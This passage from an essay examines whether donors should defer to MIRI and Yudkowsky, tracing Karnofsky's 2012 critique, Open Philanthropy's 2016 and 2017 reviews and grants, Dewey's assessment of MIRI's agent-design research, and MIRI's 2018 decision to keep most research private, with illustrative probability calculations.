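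Both versions could be accurate. A director may offer a plan as something to criticize, while a researcher hears it as the institute's official position and feels some pressure to accept it. Soares endorsed another commenter's recollections and didn't want to go through the old conversations one by one, so his reply leaves most of Taylor's specific claims about the research unresolved.

Kosoy, a research associate whom MIRI funded but didn't employ, had no inside knowledge but thought its leaders were probably acting in good faith. That seems likely, though people who sincerely believe careless talk could cause a catastrophe may press their colleagues quite hard.

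The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander disputed Taylor's explanation of the mental health problems. After his comment, which had a score of 382, the score of Taylor's post fell from above 200 to 61. In a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor (2021) reported that Yudkowsky and others had called an omission from the first post misleading. Alexander's objection might reasonably make a reader more cautious about her whole account, but it has little to do with whether MIRI's researchers could see each other's work.

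A commenter under Soares's reply worried about incentives instead, giving the example of an economist at a libertarian think tank whose leader is famous for saying that anyone who understood taxation would never stop screaming. If she found some evidence that taxes occasionally help, she might not take it to him. The commenter argued that an advocate wants people to believe a problem is extremely difficult, while a researcher should be trying to make it easy. Someone answered that MIRI was plainly a research organization, since it had said almost nothing in public for four years, and that Yudkowsky's tweets were his own. That was a fair answer in 2021, but it is less convincing now that MIRI puts communication ahead of research.

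### Yudkowsky's case against deference

Yudkowsky has often warned people against deferring too much, as even *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* acknowledges. In his fullest statement, the book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), he argues against what he calls modest epistemology, roughly the view that people should hardly ever trust their own reasoning over that of experts or of others who seem equally capable. He proposes looking at incentives instead. Nobody should expect to outguess the price of a heavily traded stock, because anyone who spots an error can profit by correcting it. The officials who set interest rates at the Bank of Japan had no such reward for getting policy right. Yudkowsky therefore thought an outsider who followed the arguments of economists critical of the bank could reasonably conclude that it was making an expensive mistake.

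Yudkowsky's test is awkward for MIRI, because it is hard to see who stood to gain by finding a mistake in the institute's choice of problems. A researcher who found one would have been arguing against the agenda she was paid to work on, and an outsider would have had to spend months on a subject that no university department rewarded. By his standard, such a mistake could have lasted a long time, even among clever and honest people.

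Telling people to think for themselves also works imperfectly when they admire the person saying it. A reader may learn from Yudkowsky to distrust academic consensus without becoming as skeptical of Yudkowsky himself. A group of such readers would argue freely with outsiders but much less with its founder.

A survey about the chance of an AI catastrophe offers little evidence of whether people inside MIRI shared Yudkowsky's conclusions, because only five respondents identified themselves as MIRI researchers. Two of them gave answers of roughly 96 to 98 percent. One commenter guessed that Yudkowsky was one of the two, but the survey was anonymous. A participant who knew the data said he was very uncertain how many of MIRI's researchers put the risk above 90 percent.

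### Does Soares's agreement count as a second opinion?

Soares wrote most of the agenda and led the institute for eight years, so he is capable of judging the work. A donor might therefore treat him as a second expert who examined Yudkowsky's approach and found it sound.

A board that included Yudkowsky chose MIRI's director. MIRI has never said that its director must agree with Yudkowsky, but that board was unlikely to appoint someone who thought the research was pointless. Most organizations with a mission sensibly choose leaders who believe in it, so the leader's belief is nearly worthless as evidence for the mission.

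Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 able people study the agenda, and each has a 60 percent chance of agreeing with it if it is sound and a 30 percent chance if it isn't. If a donor picks one of the 20 at random and learns that he agrees, her odds that the agenda is sound should double. But if the board picks a director from those who agree, she learns almost nothing from his agreement, because the chance that at least one of the 20 agrees is above 99.9 percent even if the agenda is unsound (1 − 0.7²⁰ is about 0.9992).

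She would learn far more from the number who agreed, which should be about 12 if the agenda is sound and about 6 if it isn't. But people who study an agenda and aren't convinced usually go to work on something else. The same problem affects the rest of the staff, and Karnofsky complained in 2012 that the institute hired too selectively. Taylor guessed that she wouldn't have been hired if she tended to trust her own judgement over an organization's.

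Researchers outside MIRI were free to reject Yudkowsky's research program, and many did, but their agreement with him about the danger of AI isn't fully independent of his influence. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many of today's most prominent researchers credit his writings with shaping their decision to enter the field.

It would be wrong to give Soares no weight at all, because he wasn't bound to agree about everything. Suppose the donor has already taken Yudkowsky's opinion into account. She thinks there is a 70 percent chance that Soares would have agreed whatever the merits, and a 30 percent chance that he judged the agenda independently, at the rates above. His agreement should then multiply her odds by

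(0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.88 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 1.11.

If she began at 10 percent, she should move to 11, whereas a fully independent expert with the same skill would have moved her to 18.

Her 70 percent should also vary with the question. It should be high for broad claims, such as that alignment is very hard and needs new theory, since someone who rejected those would hardly have wanted the job. It should be lower for the choice between particular lines of research, because the separate budgets of 2023 show that Soares and Yudkowsky could disagree about that and keep working together. A separate problem, unrelated to Yudkowsky, is that Soares was the main author of the agent foundations agenda, so when he endorsed it he was partly endorsing his own work.

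Yudkowsky's doubts deserve more weight than his support did. When Bourgon took over, Soares wrote that morale had been low in recent years and that he hadn't seen many hopeful paths forward. Bourgon added that both Soares and Yudkowsky had lost hope in the research directions they had liked best. The head of a research institute has good reason not to tell donors this, so it is hard to explain why he would unless he believed it. Soares's and Yudkowsky's pessimism probably isn't independent, so a donor should count it as somewhat more than one opinion and less than two. She could learn more from which projects each of them chose to fund with his own budget.

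## What did outside reviewers find in MIRI's research from 2012 to 2017?

Outside reviewers didn't have to answer to MIRI's board, which included Yudkowsky, but the most thorough assessments of its research came from one small circle. Holden Karnofsky criticized MIRI in 2012, while running the charity evaluator GiveWell. Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell, reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016, and Karnofsky was one of the three people behind its decision. Another of the three, Daniel Dewey, published his own assessment in 2017. A donor shouldn't count these as three separate verdicts, but each was more detailed than the last, and Karnofsky changed his mind about some things in between.

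### Karnofsky's critique in 2012

In May 2012, when MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute, Karnofsky (2012) explained in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* why GiveWell didn't recommend it. Part of the post disputed the institute's arguments about AI, and the rest asked whether the organization was worth supporting. A reader reposted the second part as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique* for separate discussion.

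Karnofsky thought the institute's claims were so important that, if it argued them well, they should have won more impressive endorsements. People had pointed him to the investor Peter Thiel and to Ray Kurzweil. But he could find no public statement by either man supporting the institute's specific views, and their talks at its conferences suggested that they didn't agree with them. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to expect openness and strong institutions to keep AI safe. Karnofsky thought they might be supporting the institute because they liked the conference. If so, donors were wrong to treat their support as an endorsement of the research.

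He also complained that the institute avoided tests of itself. It had committed to few measurable goals, apart from minor ones such as a new website and vague ones such as more papers. It published little for the size of its staff, who seemed to spend most of their time on LessWrong posts, rationality training and other work not obviously connected to AI. (In 2009 someone had also stolen nearly $119,000 from it, more than a fifth of that year's budget, which Karnofsky regarded as a serious failure of hiring or financial controls.)

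Karnofsky also didn't think that Yudkowsky's blog posts on reasoning, known as the Sequences, showed that Yudkowsky was unusually rational. He had read most of them, enjoyed them and disagreed with very little, but he compared them to pleasant and accurate essays about basketball, which wouldn't show that their author could play. He suspected that some fans credited Yudkowsky with superior rationality because the essays seemed clever, without asking how much in them was new or useful.

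The comparison is a little unfair, since writing well about reasoning takes some reasoning, whereas writing about basketball takes no athletic ability. It works better against a further conclusion donors were tempted to draw, that someone who writes good essays can also run a research institute or solve its mathematical problems. Karnofsky wanted to see achievements such as successful companies, major prizes or clear innovations.

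Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, read a draft and told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, especially about the organization's past competence, or incorrect but "not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". Karnofsky counted this reply strongly in the institute's favour. Muehlhauser also recalled that when he became director and phoned the institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked them for advice.

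Nobody had yet reviewed the institute's technical work for GiveWell, so Karnofsky's main evidence about its output was how little there was. His point about endorsements relied on reputation, which in this case counted against the institute.

### Why Karnofsky changed his mind about AI risk

Karnofsky later abandoned the part of his argument based on reputation. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016), he recalled that he had once considered the lack of endorsements the most important fact about MIRI. He had assumed that any topic so important would have a community of experts, and that if they were ignoring MIRI, they probably had strong objections they hadn't bothered to write down.

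Karnofsky even had a guess about the objection. MIRI worried about agents, systems that choose and carry out actions to reach a goal. He thought people might instead build tools, which would work out answers for humans to act on.

After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI, and came to suspect that most of their colleagues had no particular objection. They weren't interested in the subject, or were afraid of looking unserious. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it, since it made much the same argument that MIRI had been making without success. Instead it won a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real problem. The critics Karnofsky read weren't convincing, and none of the AI researchers among them used his argument about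 tools. A conference in early 2015 settled the matter for him. (He thought the book stated the case more clearly and carefully than MIRI had, though it may also have helped that its author was an Oxford professor.)

He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that he knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about the subject than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. In 2016 Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Open Philanthropy would place a larger bet on this cause that year than on any other focus area.

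By Karnofsky's later judgement, MIRI had been right that the danger deserved serious attention, and he had been wrong to dismiss it because experts were silent. This did not settle whether MIRI's research was good. He thought the organization had become more focused since 2012, but he did not say that he had misjudged its earlier work.

He also drew a general lesson, that he should be slower to treat missing endorsements as evidence against an argument. A donor could easily apply this lesson too broadly. Most AI researchers in 2012 had never considered MIRI's argument, so their silence was weak evidence against it. The same reasoning doesn't apply to an expert who has read a paper and found it unimpressive.

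### How Open Philanthropy reviewed the research

By 2016 Open Philanthropy agreed with MIRI that the problem was important, so it could focus on whether MIRI's work was helping. It asked for five recent papers or results that MIRI considered especially noteworthy. All five belonged to HRAD. Four were about logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about claims that follow from what a reasoner already knows but would take too long to work out. The fifth was about how a computer system could reliably reason about programs like itself.

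Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute and to avoid papers that its adviser Paul Christiano might have helped to write. Each of the four written papers was read by two of four technical advisers. The advisers were Christiano, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI asked Open Philanthropy to keep the fifth result, on logical induction, confidential for the time being, so only Christiano and Dewey assessed it. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and why it might matter.

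All of the advisers already knew MIRI's ideas. In a conversation about strategy with MIRI (2013), Karnofsky said that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often talked about how bad they thought some of MIRI's choices were. Christiano had collaborated with MIRI and was generally the most optimistic of the four. A panel with opposing leanings is probably better than one whose members all lean the same way.

The group's first conclusion was that MIRI had made fairly limited progress on its agenda. Reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The one clear exception was "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done. (HOL is a system in which a computer checks mathematical proofs.) The technical advisers compared the total reviewed output to what an intelligent graduate student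 might produce in one to three years without supervision, and thought a supervised student would have done substantially more.

The second conclusion was that the agenda had little potential to reduce the danger compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. Most of the advisers didn't think solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called this conclusion particularly tentative, and some advisers thought versions of the research could be very valuable if pursued well.

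### What the reviewers wrote

Two of the papers each developed half of one idea. "Inductive Coherence" gives a way to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical claims while respecting their logical connections. For example, if two claims can't both be true, their probabilities should add to no more than 1. "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" is about noticing patterns. After seeing enough digits of π, a good reasoner should think that a distant digit is as likely to be a 5 as a 3, even without a proof that the digits are evenly spread.

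One reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" liked the general area but wasn't excited by the particular problems, and thought the authors were clever people with "no real computer science sensibilities". Another wanted a natural example in which the method did better than earlier methods. A reviewer of "Asymptotic Convergence" found several gaps in the proof of the main theorem but suspected the authors could fix them with considerable effort. Another thought the paper added very little to what people already knew.

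In Soares (2016), *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, MIRI's director accepted much of this. He agreed that the proof was "a bit lax", and Jessica Taylor published clarifications. He also agreed with nearly all of the last review. But he thought the interesting discovery was that the simplest methods for respecting logic and for learning patterns didn't work together. MIRI's attempts to combine them had led to logical induction.

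Soares thought he and the reviewers disagreed mainly on two other points. He was more pessimistic than they were about aligning a very capable system whose reasoning nobody understands in principle. He also thought basic research could more easily change which kind of advanced AI arrives first. Someone who doubts either claim could check every proof, find no errors and still think the papers were a poor use of money.

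### Does it matter that MIRI predicted the result?

Before the reviews, Open Philanthropy asked Soares how he expected them to go. He gave these probabilities for the outside reviewers.

| Paper | Good | "Meh" | Bad | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Mostly unimpressed |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 8% | 57% | 35% | Unimpressed, with gaps in a proof |
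| "Optimal Predictors" | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | 10% | 65% | 25% | Impressed |

So he was broadly right about the reception, but he had given the paper that did best only a 10 percent chance of a good review. He had also written that he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws.

Open Philanthropy noted MIRI's prediction that reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had far more time to talk to its researchers. An objection made in advance is much more credible than one made after a bad result. If MIRI was right, an enthusiastic review should have changed a donor's mind more than an unimpressed one, which MIRI's supporters should have liked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer would be unimpressed by 80 percent of valuable research agendas and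 95 percent of worthless ones. A donor who thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the agenda is valuable should lower that to about 22 percent after one unimpressed review. But an enthusiastic review is four times as likely if the agenda is valuable, so it should raise the donor's estimate from 25 to 57 percent.

Soares's document includes an email from Yudkowsky, also written before the reviews, with a more ambitious objection. Yudkowsky thought that useful ideas for safe AI would probably have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years would think the solution was obvious. Where MIRI's current solution looked difficult, he thought its researchers were probably still confused. One of his examples was an AI's off switch, which people used to joke might be dangerous to hold. He thought it was progress to pose an open problem instead, how to make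 an AI indifferent to whether anybody switches it off, even though the first proposed solution failed completely.

This argument has some merit, since a clear statement of a problem can be worth more than a hard theorem. But if reviewers should expect the best work to look easy, a donor still can't conclude that work is good because it looks easy to them. She needs another test. Yudkowsky supplied part of one when he wrote that simple ideas of this kind would help to win over future graduate students. If he was right, other researchers should be taking up MIRI's problems, and a donor can check whether they are.

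### The dispute over which papers to review

Soares later said that the papers probably weren't suited to the use Open Philanthropy made of them. MIRI had sent the 2015 results it considered most important, which weren't necessarily the ones that would impress a stranger. If he had been choosing papers to impress a stranger, he might have replaced "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence" with two other papers. MIRI had submitted one of those two, but Open Philanthropy decided not to review it because it didn't meet other criteria.

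Soares also described a misunderstanding about the low probabilities he had given. He meant that these papers were weak evidence about MIRI's technical ability. Open Philanthropy's staff thought he meant only that outside reviews would be weak evidence, so they still relied heavily on their own advisers' opinions of the papers. Soares took much of the blame for communicating badly, and said he had wrongly assumed that Dewey understood concepts Soares had explained.

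One critic wasn't persuaded, because people had doubted the technical quality of MIRI's work for years, and not sending the papers that academics would respect most seemed an odd mistake. The critic thought it more likely that MIRI was working on the wrong problems, or wasn't doing much good research, than that everyone had misunderstood it. Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before, so the critic found it hard to imagine a more sympathetic review. If Dewey couldn't see the value of the agenda after 100 hours, the critic argued, MIRI would struggle to persuade the wider field.

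The choice of papers probably made MIRI's researchers look less able than they were, partly because Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff. But MIRI had published only about ten papers on its agendas in the period, so it had few better ones to offer. The choice matters less for the verdict on relevance, which depended on whether solving the agenda's problems would make AI safer. Dewey tried to answer that question directly in long conversations with MIRI's staff.

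The comparison with a graduate student also annoyed some supporters. A donor who gave to MIRI that year found it bemusingly unfair, because he would have been delighted if a bright student working alone on AI safety for three years had produced the same work. He thought the reviewers might have focused too much on the difficulty of the theorems and too little on the value of framing new problems. One of the reviewers replied that they had cared a lot about this, and pointed to a report that raised the question of why the properties studied in "Inductive Coherence" were the right ones. The donor accepted that he had misjudged the review. He still gave MIRI some benefit of the doubt, partly because its researchers had once spent more than a year trying to explain why decision theory mattered for AI, and he eventually saw that it might.

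That is a modest but legitimate use of a track record. He had seen these researchers get a similar question right before they could explain it, and that is better evidence about their research judgement than admiration for Yudkowsky's essays would be.

### Why MIRI received $500,000 anyway

If the review had been favourable, Open Philanthropy could have granted MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It gave $500,000 instead, mainly because it had reservations about the research. It could have defended any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose one that would signal that it saw substantial value in MIRI but didn't fully endorse it.

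It had quite a few reasons, including that MIRI had been "among the first to articulate the value alignment problem in great detail".

| Reason for the grant | What it mostly rested on |
|---|---|
| The unfavourable assessment might be wrong, because few people were qualified to make it and MIRI had worked on the subject for years when few others did | Doubt about the review, and MIRI's early start |
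| MIRI would add to the number of safety researchers and the variety of their approaches | Expected effect on the field |
| The research might improve, since MIRI had a new machine learning agenda and a promising unpublished result | Hopes for future output |
| MIRI had explained the alignment problem early and in depth | Past contribution |
| It had helped other researchers and groups, including CFAR, in ways that were hard to foresee, and might do so again | Past contribution |
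| It shared Open Philanthropy's values | Trust in the people |
| It worked only on AI risk and could use more money immediately | Practical convenience |
| Its senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review, and Open Philanthropy expected to ask for more | Payment for time |

Open Philanthropy didn't put a weight on each reason, so nobody can say how much of the $500,000 was for MIRI having been early. Being early certainly mattered, because the advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI should receive some support in recognition of it. Rewarding a past achievement isn't in itself deference, since a funder can do so, as a prize committee does, without believing anything about the recipient's current work.

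But Open Philanthropy also cited MIRI's early start as grounds for doubting the unfavourable assessment, and again as a sign that MIRI might do more good in unpredictable ways. The second inference is fairly sensible, since an organization that has noticed something important once might do it again. The early start is a weaker reason to doubt the assessment, because pioneers may be attached to their theories, as Garfinkel later warned. Open Philanthropy may also have counted the early start more than once by using it in three places, but it gave no weights, so we can't tell.

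The review still had a large effect, if the roughly $1 million a year that MIRI didn't receive because of it is a fair measure. Open Philanthropy also wrote that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support for more than two or three years without a stronger case for the research. It believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid to work on it because they might be associated with MIRI.

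### Dewey's assessment in 2017

Open Philanthropy had promised to explain its doubts in more detail. Dewey did so in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017), which he wrote on his own behalf and expected to be mistaken in places.

He had often come away from conversations with MIRI without a crisp argument for HRAD, so he and Karnofsky wrote one themselves:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and in many cases people won't be able to intervene once it is capable enough.
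2. Without a satisfying account of how an AI should reason and make decisions, its designers will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even small mistakes are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. The designers should therefore begin by understanding what they are doing, which is what HRAD is for.

Soares thought this was a decent summary but wanted to change the third step. He didn't expect advanced AI to need bug-free code, and he thought a serious flaw would most likely just stop the system from working. He was worried about early choices that look minor but are hard to undo. In the early 1970s, for example, the designers of the C programming language decided to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and this was still a major source of security holes decades later.

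Dewey agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying, and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI if nobody could explain why it was safe. But he doubted that HRAD would supply the explanation. He knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system. The obvious candidate was AIXI, an idealized agent built on Solomonoff's method of prediction. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered that much weaker than the benefit MIRI hoped for.

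He also thought that if HRAD were very promising, more AI researchers would have become strong advocates for it. This argument might seem risky after Karnofsky's experience, and Dewey accepted that MIRI's position outside academia and its unusual writing might put people off. For example, he believed that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, although few philosophers had taken it up.

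But he had some evidence that HRAD was different. The paid reviewers had generally described the papers accurately and praised some of them, which they probably wouldn't have done if they had simply found MIRI strange. He knew the technical advisers well and was confident that their opinions came from their knowledge and research taste. Researchers had also been happy to work on other problems MIRI helped to raise. For example, researchers and students at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley were publishing papers on specifying values and building systems that accept correction.

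That last comparison is a fair test of Yudkowsky's claim about simple ideas. Off switches and correction attracted younger researchers, so MIRI deserves credit for helping to make those problems clear. Logical uncertainty and reasoning about oneself mostly didn't, even though MIRI promoted them too.

### From 20 percent to 10

Because of these doubts, Dewey thought there was about a 20 percent chance that HRAD would significantly help people build aligned AI in time, assuming it reached a high level of maturity and researchers did relatively little other alignment work.

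Dewey then compared HRAD with the alternatives. He thought the most promising was to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an idea he took largely from Christiano. If people would endorse each step of a system's reasoning, the system is much less likely to reach a very harmful conclusion. Dewey thought it about 75 percent likely that this kind of research was more promising than HRAD. HRAD would add little if this research succeeded, so he lowered his credence in HRAD to about 10 percent and thought that figure should guide funding.

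A commenter worried that Christiano's approach looked better only because fewer people had tried to find its flaws. Christiano agreed that it had received less discussion, but said it was more concrete, and some of it was already in code, so critics had more to attack. He also expected many of its problems to turn up in MIRI's approach eventually.

Dewey's 10 percent already included some deference. He wrote that MIRI's researchers were thoughtful and dedicated and had a good track record in thinking about existential risk from AI. Their confidence in HRAD, and that of some others in effective altruism, did "significantly raise the minimum credence" he was willing to give it. He thought it would be wrong to give only a 1 percent chance that their views were closer to the truth than his.

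He didn't say how much difference this made, but it could have been a lot. Suppose his own arguments would have left him at 4 percent, and MIRI's researchers were at 70. If he gave their view a weight of 10 percent, he would end up at

0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 70% = 3.6% + 7% = 10.6%,

with about two thirds of the total coming from their confidence. If he gave it a weight of only 1 percent, he would be just under 5. A little trust in very confident people can account for most of a small probability.

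Dewey's trust came from five years of conversations with these researchers, not from their fame, and 1 percent would indeed have been a very low estimate. But the one achievement he singled out was that MIRI had been among the first to argue strongly that AI might threaten humanity's existence. That is evidence of skill at noticing a danger, and he was using it to estimate whether a mathematical program would reduce the danger. The researchers had also chosen to work on HRAD, so their confidence in it isn't surprising. By then, he and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write more detailed arguments for the work and hadn't found them persuasive, so MIRI's remaining influence on his estimate was deference.

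Dewey was excited to support at least some HRAD work, because few others would fund it and MIRI could readily use the money. But he thought other safety research did more to bring new people into the field. He thought MIRI was about the right size and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

### The grant of 2017

Later that year Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The annual amount, $1.25 million, was two and a half times the earlier grant and was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

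The main change was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher. Scott Garrabrant's paper treats probabilities as prices in a market. Each contract pays $1 if a mathematical claim turns out to be true, so a price of 60 cents represents a probability of 60 percent. A separate process keeps proving theorems, gradually revealing which contracts pay. The paper's central requirement is that no trader who follows a reasonably fast procedure can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

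If the market kept charging 30 cents for the claim that a far-off digit of π is a 5, for one digit after another, a trader could sell all of these contracts and make an average of about 20 cents on each as the answers came in. To prevent this, the prices have to settle near 10 cents, so they come to reflect the pattern in the digits without waiting for proofs. The same requirement forces prices to respect logical connections eventually, because a trader could also exploit two incompatible claims whose prices add up to more than $1. The paper describes a method that meets this requirement and therefore does both of the jobs that the earlier papers had handled separately.

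Logical induction is far too slow for practical use. Soares had defended this kind of slowness in 2016, arguing that earlier ideal theories of prediction couldn't run on any computer at all. Logical induction is a response to the complaint that MIRI's results were technically unimpressive, but it does less to address the complaint about relevance, since even an impressive theory of reasoning may have nothing to do with how a trained neural network behaves.

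This was the confidential result from the 2016 review, so Open Philanthropy had known about it when it made the smaller grant. The new evidence was an outside reviewer's opinion. Open Philanthropy described the reviewer as interested in AI safety, generally regarded as outstanding in machine learning, and rated outstanding by at least one of its close advisers. It had not previously found anyone with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

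Reputation therefore mattered here too, though it was the reviewer's. Relying on an expert's standing is sensible for a funder that can't judge a result itself, and this expert had at least read the paper. It is harder to know how much one enthusiastic review should count. With the invented numbers used earlier, it more than makes up for four unimpressed reviews, but if there were nine unimpressed reviews, the donor should be slightly less hopeful than before anyone read the work. Open Philanthropy didn't say how many people had assessed logical induction, and most of its earlier reviewers had read other papers, so an outsider can't do this calculation.

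Open Philanthropy was still skeptical of MIRI's research, given the balance of its advisers' opinions. But it thought there was now a much stronger case that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable, which is compatible with Dewey's 10 percent. A second reason for the increase was that Open Philanthropy had by then made several other grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI was less likely to look like a special endorsement.

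It also wrote that it would not generally give a comparable grant to any lab based on such a review alone. The review mattered so much because of the original case for MIRI, especially its thoughtfulness about AI risk, shared values, distinctive perspective and history in the field. An unknown group with the same theorem and the same favourable review would probably have received less. MIRI's history helped the favourable review raise its grant in 2017, though it had not stopped an unfavourable assessment from limiting the grant in 2016.

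Open Philanthropy shared less with other donors the second time. In 2016 it published the outside reviews of three papers, without the reviewers' names, so anyone with the right training could judge whether the gaps in the proof were serious. When a commentator later asked about the 2017 review, Open Philanthropy replied that it didn't have permission to share the reviewer's identity or reasoning. A donor who wanted to follow its lead had to trust its judgment of an unnamed reviewer's opinion, although she could still read Garrabrant's paper herself.

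## How was MIRI judged after it stopped publishing most of its research?

Donors had nothing to read about most of the work MIRI did after logical induction. In November 2018, Soares (2018) announced in *2018 Update* that the institute would keep most of its new results private.

### The policy and the reasons for it

The private work included projects that MIRI had started in 2017, based on ideas from Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. The most ambitious aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method behind nearly all modern AI. Gradient descent improves a system by making many small adjustments to its internal numbers, and it produces capable systems that nobody fully understands. MIRI wanted an equally general method that would produce systems that were transparent from the start. Its staff wrote software to test their intuitions, so MIRI could now use good engineers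 as well as an unusual kind of mathematician.

Soares called the purpose of this work "deconfusion", which roughly means making people able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. At ten, he was confused about infinity (how can infinity plus eight still be infinity?), as were the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty, he had resolved his confusion by learning concepts that later mathematicians worked out. He thought people who talk about "aiming" a powerful AI at a goal are still confused in this way.

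Under the new policy, which MIRI called "nondisclosed-by-default", a result stayed inside the institute unless somebody decided to release it, usually for a specific safety benefit. One reason was that publishing results might help people build more powerful AI. Soares gave the example of interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors in a calculation and couldn't be used that way. Probability theory can't recognize a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the development of machine learning. Soares couldn't tell in advance whether MIRI's ideas would turn out more like interval arithmetic or probability theory.

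Soares's other reasons were mostly about speed. MIRI's researchers had been avoiding ideas they hadn't yet checked for danger, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Keeping research private would also save the time they spent explaining half-formed intuitions to outsiders. Soares didn't think outsiders would miss much, since AI researchers weren't using logical induction and readers of MIRI's papers often misunderstood their point. He compared the work to Michael Faraday's notes on electricity and magnetism, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned hundreds of pages into a few equations.

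Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* describes the policy as a way to prevent misuse of sensitive work. That was part of its purpose, but much of Soares's case for it would apply equally to research with no dangerous uses. The difference matters to a donor. MIRI should hide a dangerous result from the public but could still show it to a reviewer it trusts, whereas even a sympathetic reviewer is a distraction if the aim is to spare researchers the work of justifying themselves.

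Soares acknowledged that the policy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit people and get useful criticism, and harder for donors to know whether the work deserved support. He expected MIRI to face most of these problems in full. They had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. It now seemed workable partly because money was less of a constraint, so donors got less evidence at a time when MIRI had less need to satisfy them.

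### What outsiders could still judge

The policy didn't hide everything, because Soares had described the general aims of the research. He also wrote that anyone who wasn't excited by logical induction or functional decision theory probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either. The doubts Open Philanthropy's advisers had about such theory seem to apply even more strongly to a replacement for gradient descent. MIRI wasn't trying to match existing methods for efficiency or ease of use, so a skeptic could fairly ask why a company close to building AGI would switch.

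A donor couldn't see whether the project was making progress. As recently as March, according to MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), Scott Garrabrant had taken over from Soares the job of predicting how much progress MIRI would make in each of five research areas. Outsiders can check predictions like these only if the results are published.

Suppose a donor gives the undisclosed work a 25 percent chance of being valuable, mostly because of the reputation of the people doing it. If MIRI would publish nothing whether the work went well or badly, its silence isn't evidence either way, and her estimate should still be 25 percent after five years. Her estimate therefore depends on reputation for as long as the secrecy lasts, even if she reasons correctly.

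The decision to become secretive might be evidence about the quality of the institute's results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 percent of institutes with good results would adopt such a policy, and 15 percent of institutes with poor ones, because they have less to lose by it. Her estimate of the chance that the institute has good results should then fall from 25 percent to 18 percent. But someone who thinks good results in this field are likely to be dangerous could swap the 10 and 15 percent and become more hopeful.

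MIRI did mention one result that outsiders could look out for. While working on the new projects, Soares had come across a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, which asks how an AI can trust a successor that reasons by the same rules. He said a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually", and MIRI told donors in that year's fundraiser that it was forthcoming. A commenter later noted that the paper still hadn't appeared, but said he definitely trusted Soares to be telling the truth. Soares probably was, but honest mathematicians can still make mistakes, as happened with one of MIRI's published proofs, in which a reviewer found gaps in 2016.

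Job applicants had even less information, relative to what they were giving up. Soares offered engineers work that "Eliezer, Benya, myself", and other safety researchers thought had a significant chance of improving humanity's odds. Applicants could question the staff in interviews, but they couldn't read the research before deciding whether to spend years on it, so they had to rely heavily on the judgment of the people who had thought of it.

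### The decision theory that philosophers could read

Some of MIRI's work stayed public, and its decision theory got a fair amount of criticism. In his 2019 question session, Shlegeris warned that he couldn't answer many questions about the undisclosed research he worked on, but when someone asked why academic philosophers were skeptical of MIRI's decision theory, he could answer in detail. He had read the criticisms by the philosophers Will MacAskill and Wolfgang Schwarz and found them unpersuasive, which left him disagreeing with the most obvious experts. But he guessed that Schwarz was completely right that MIRI's paper didn't engage properly with earlier philosophical work.

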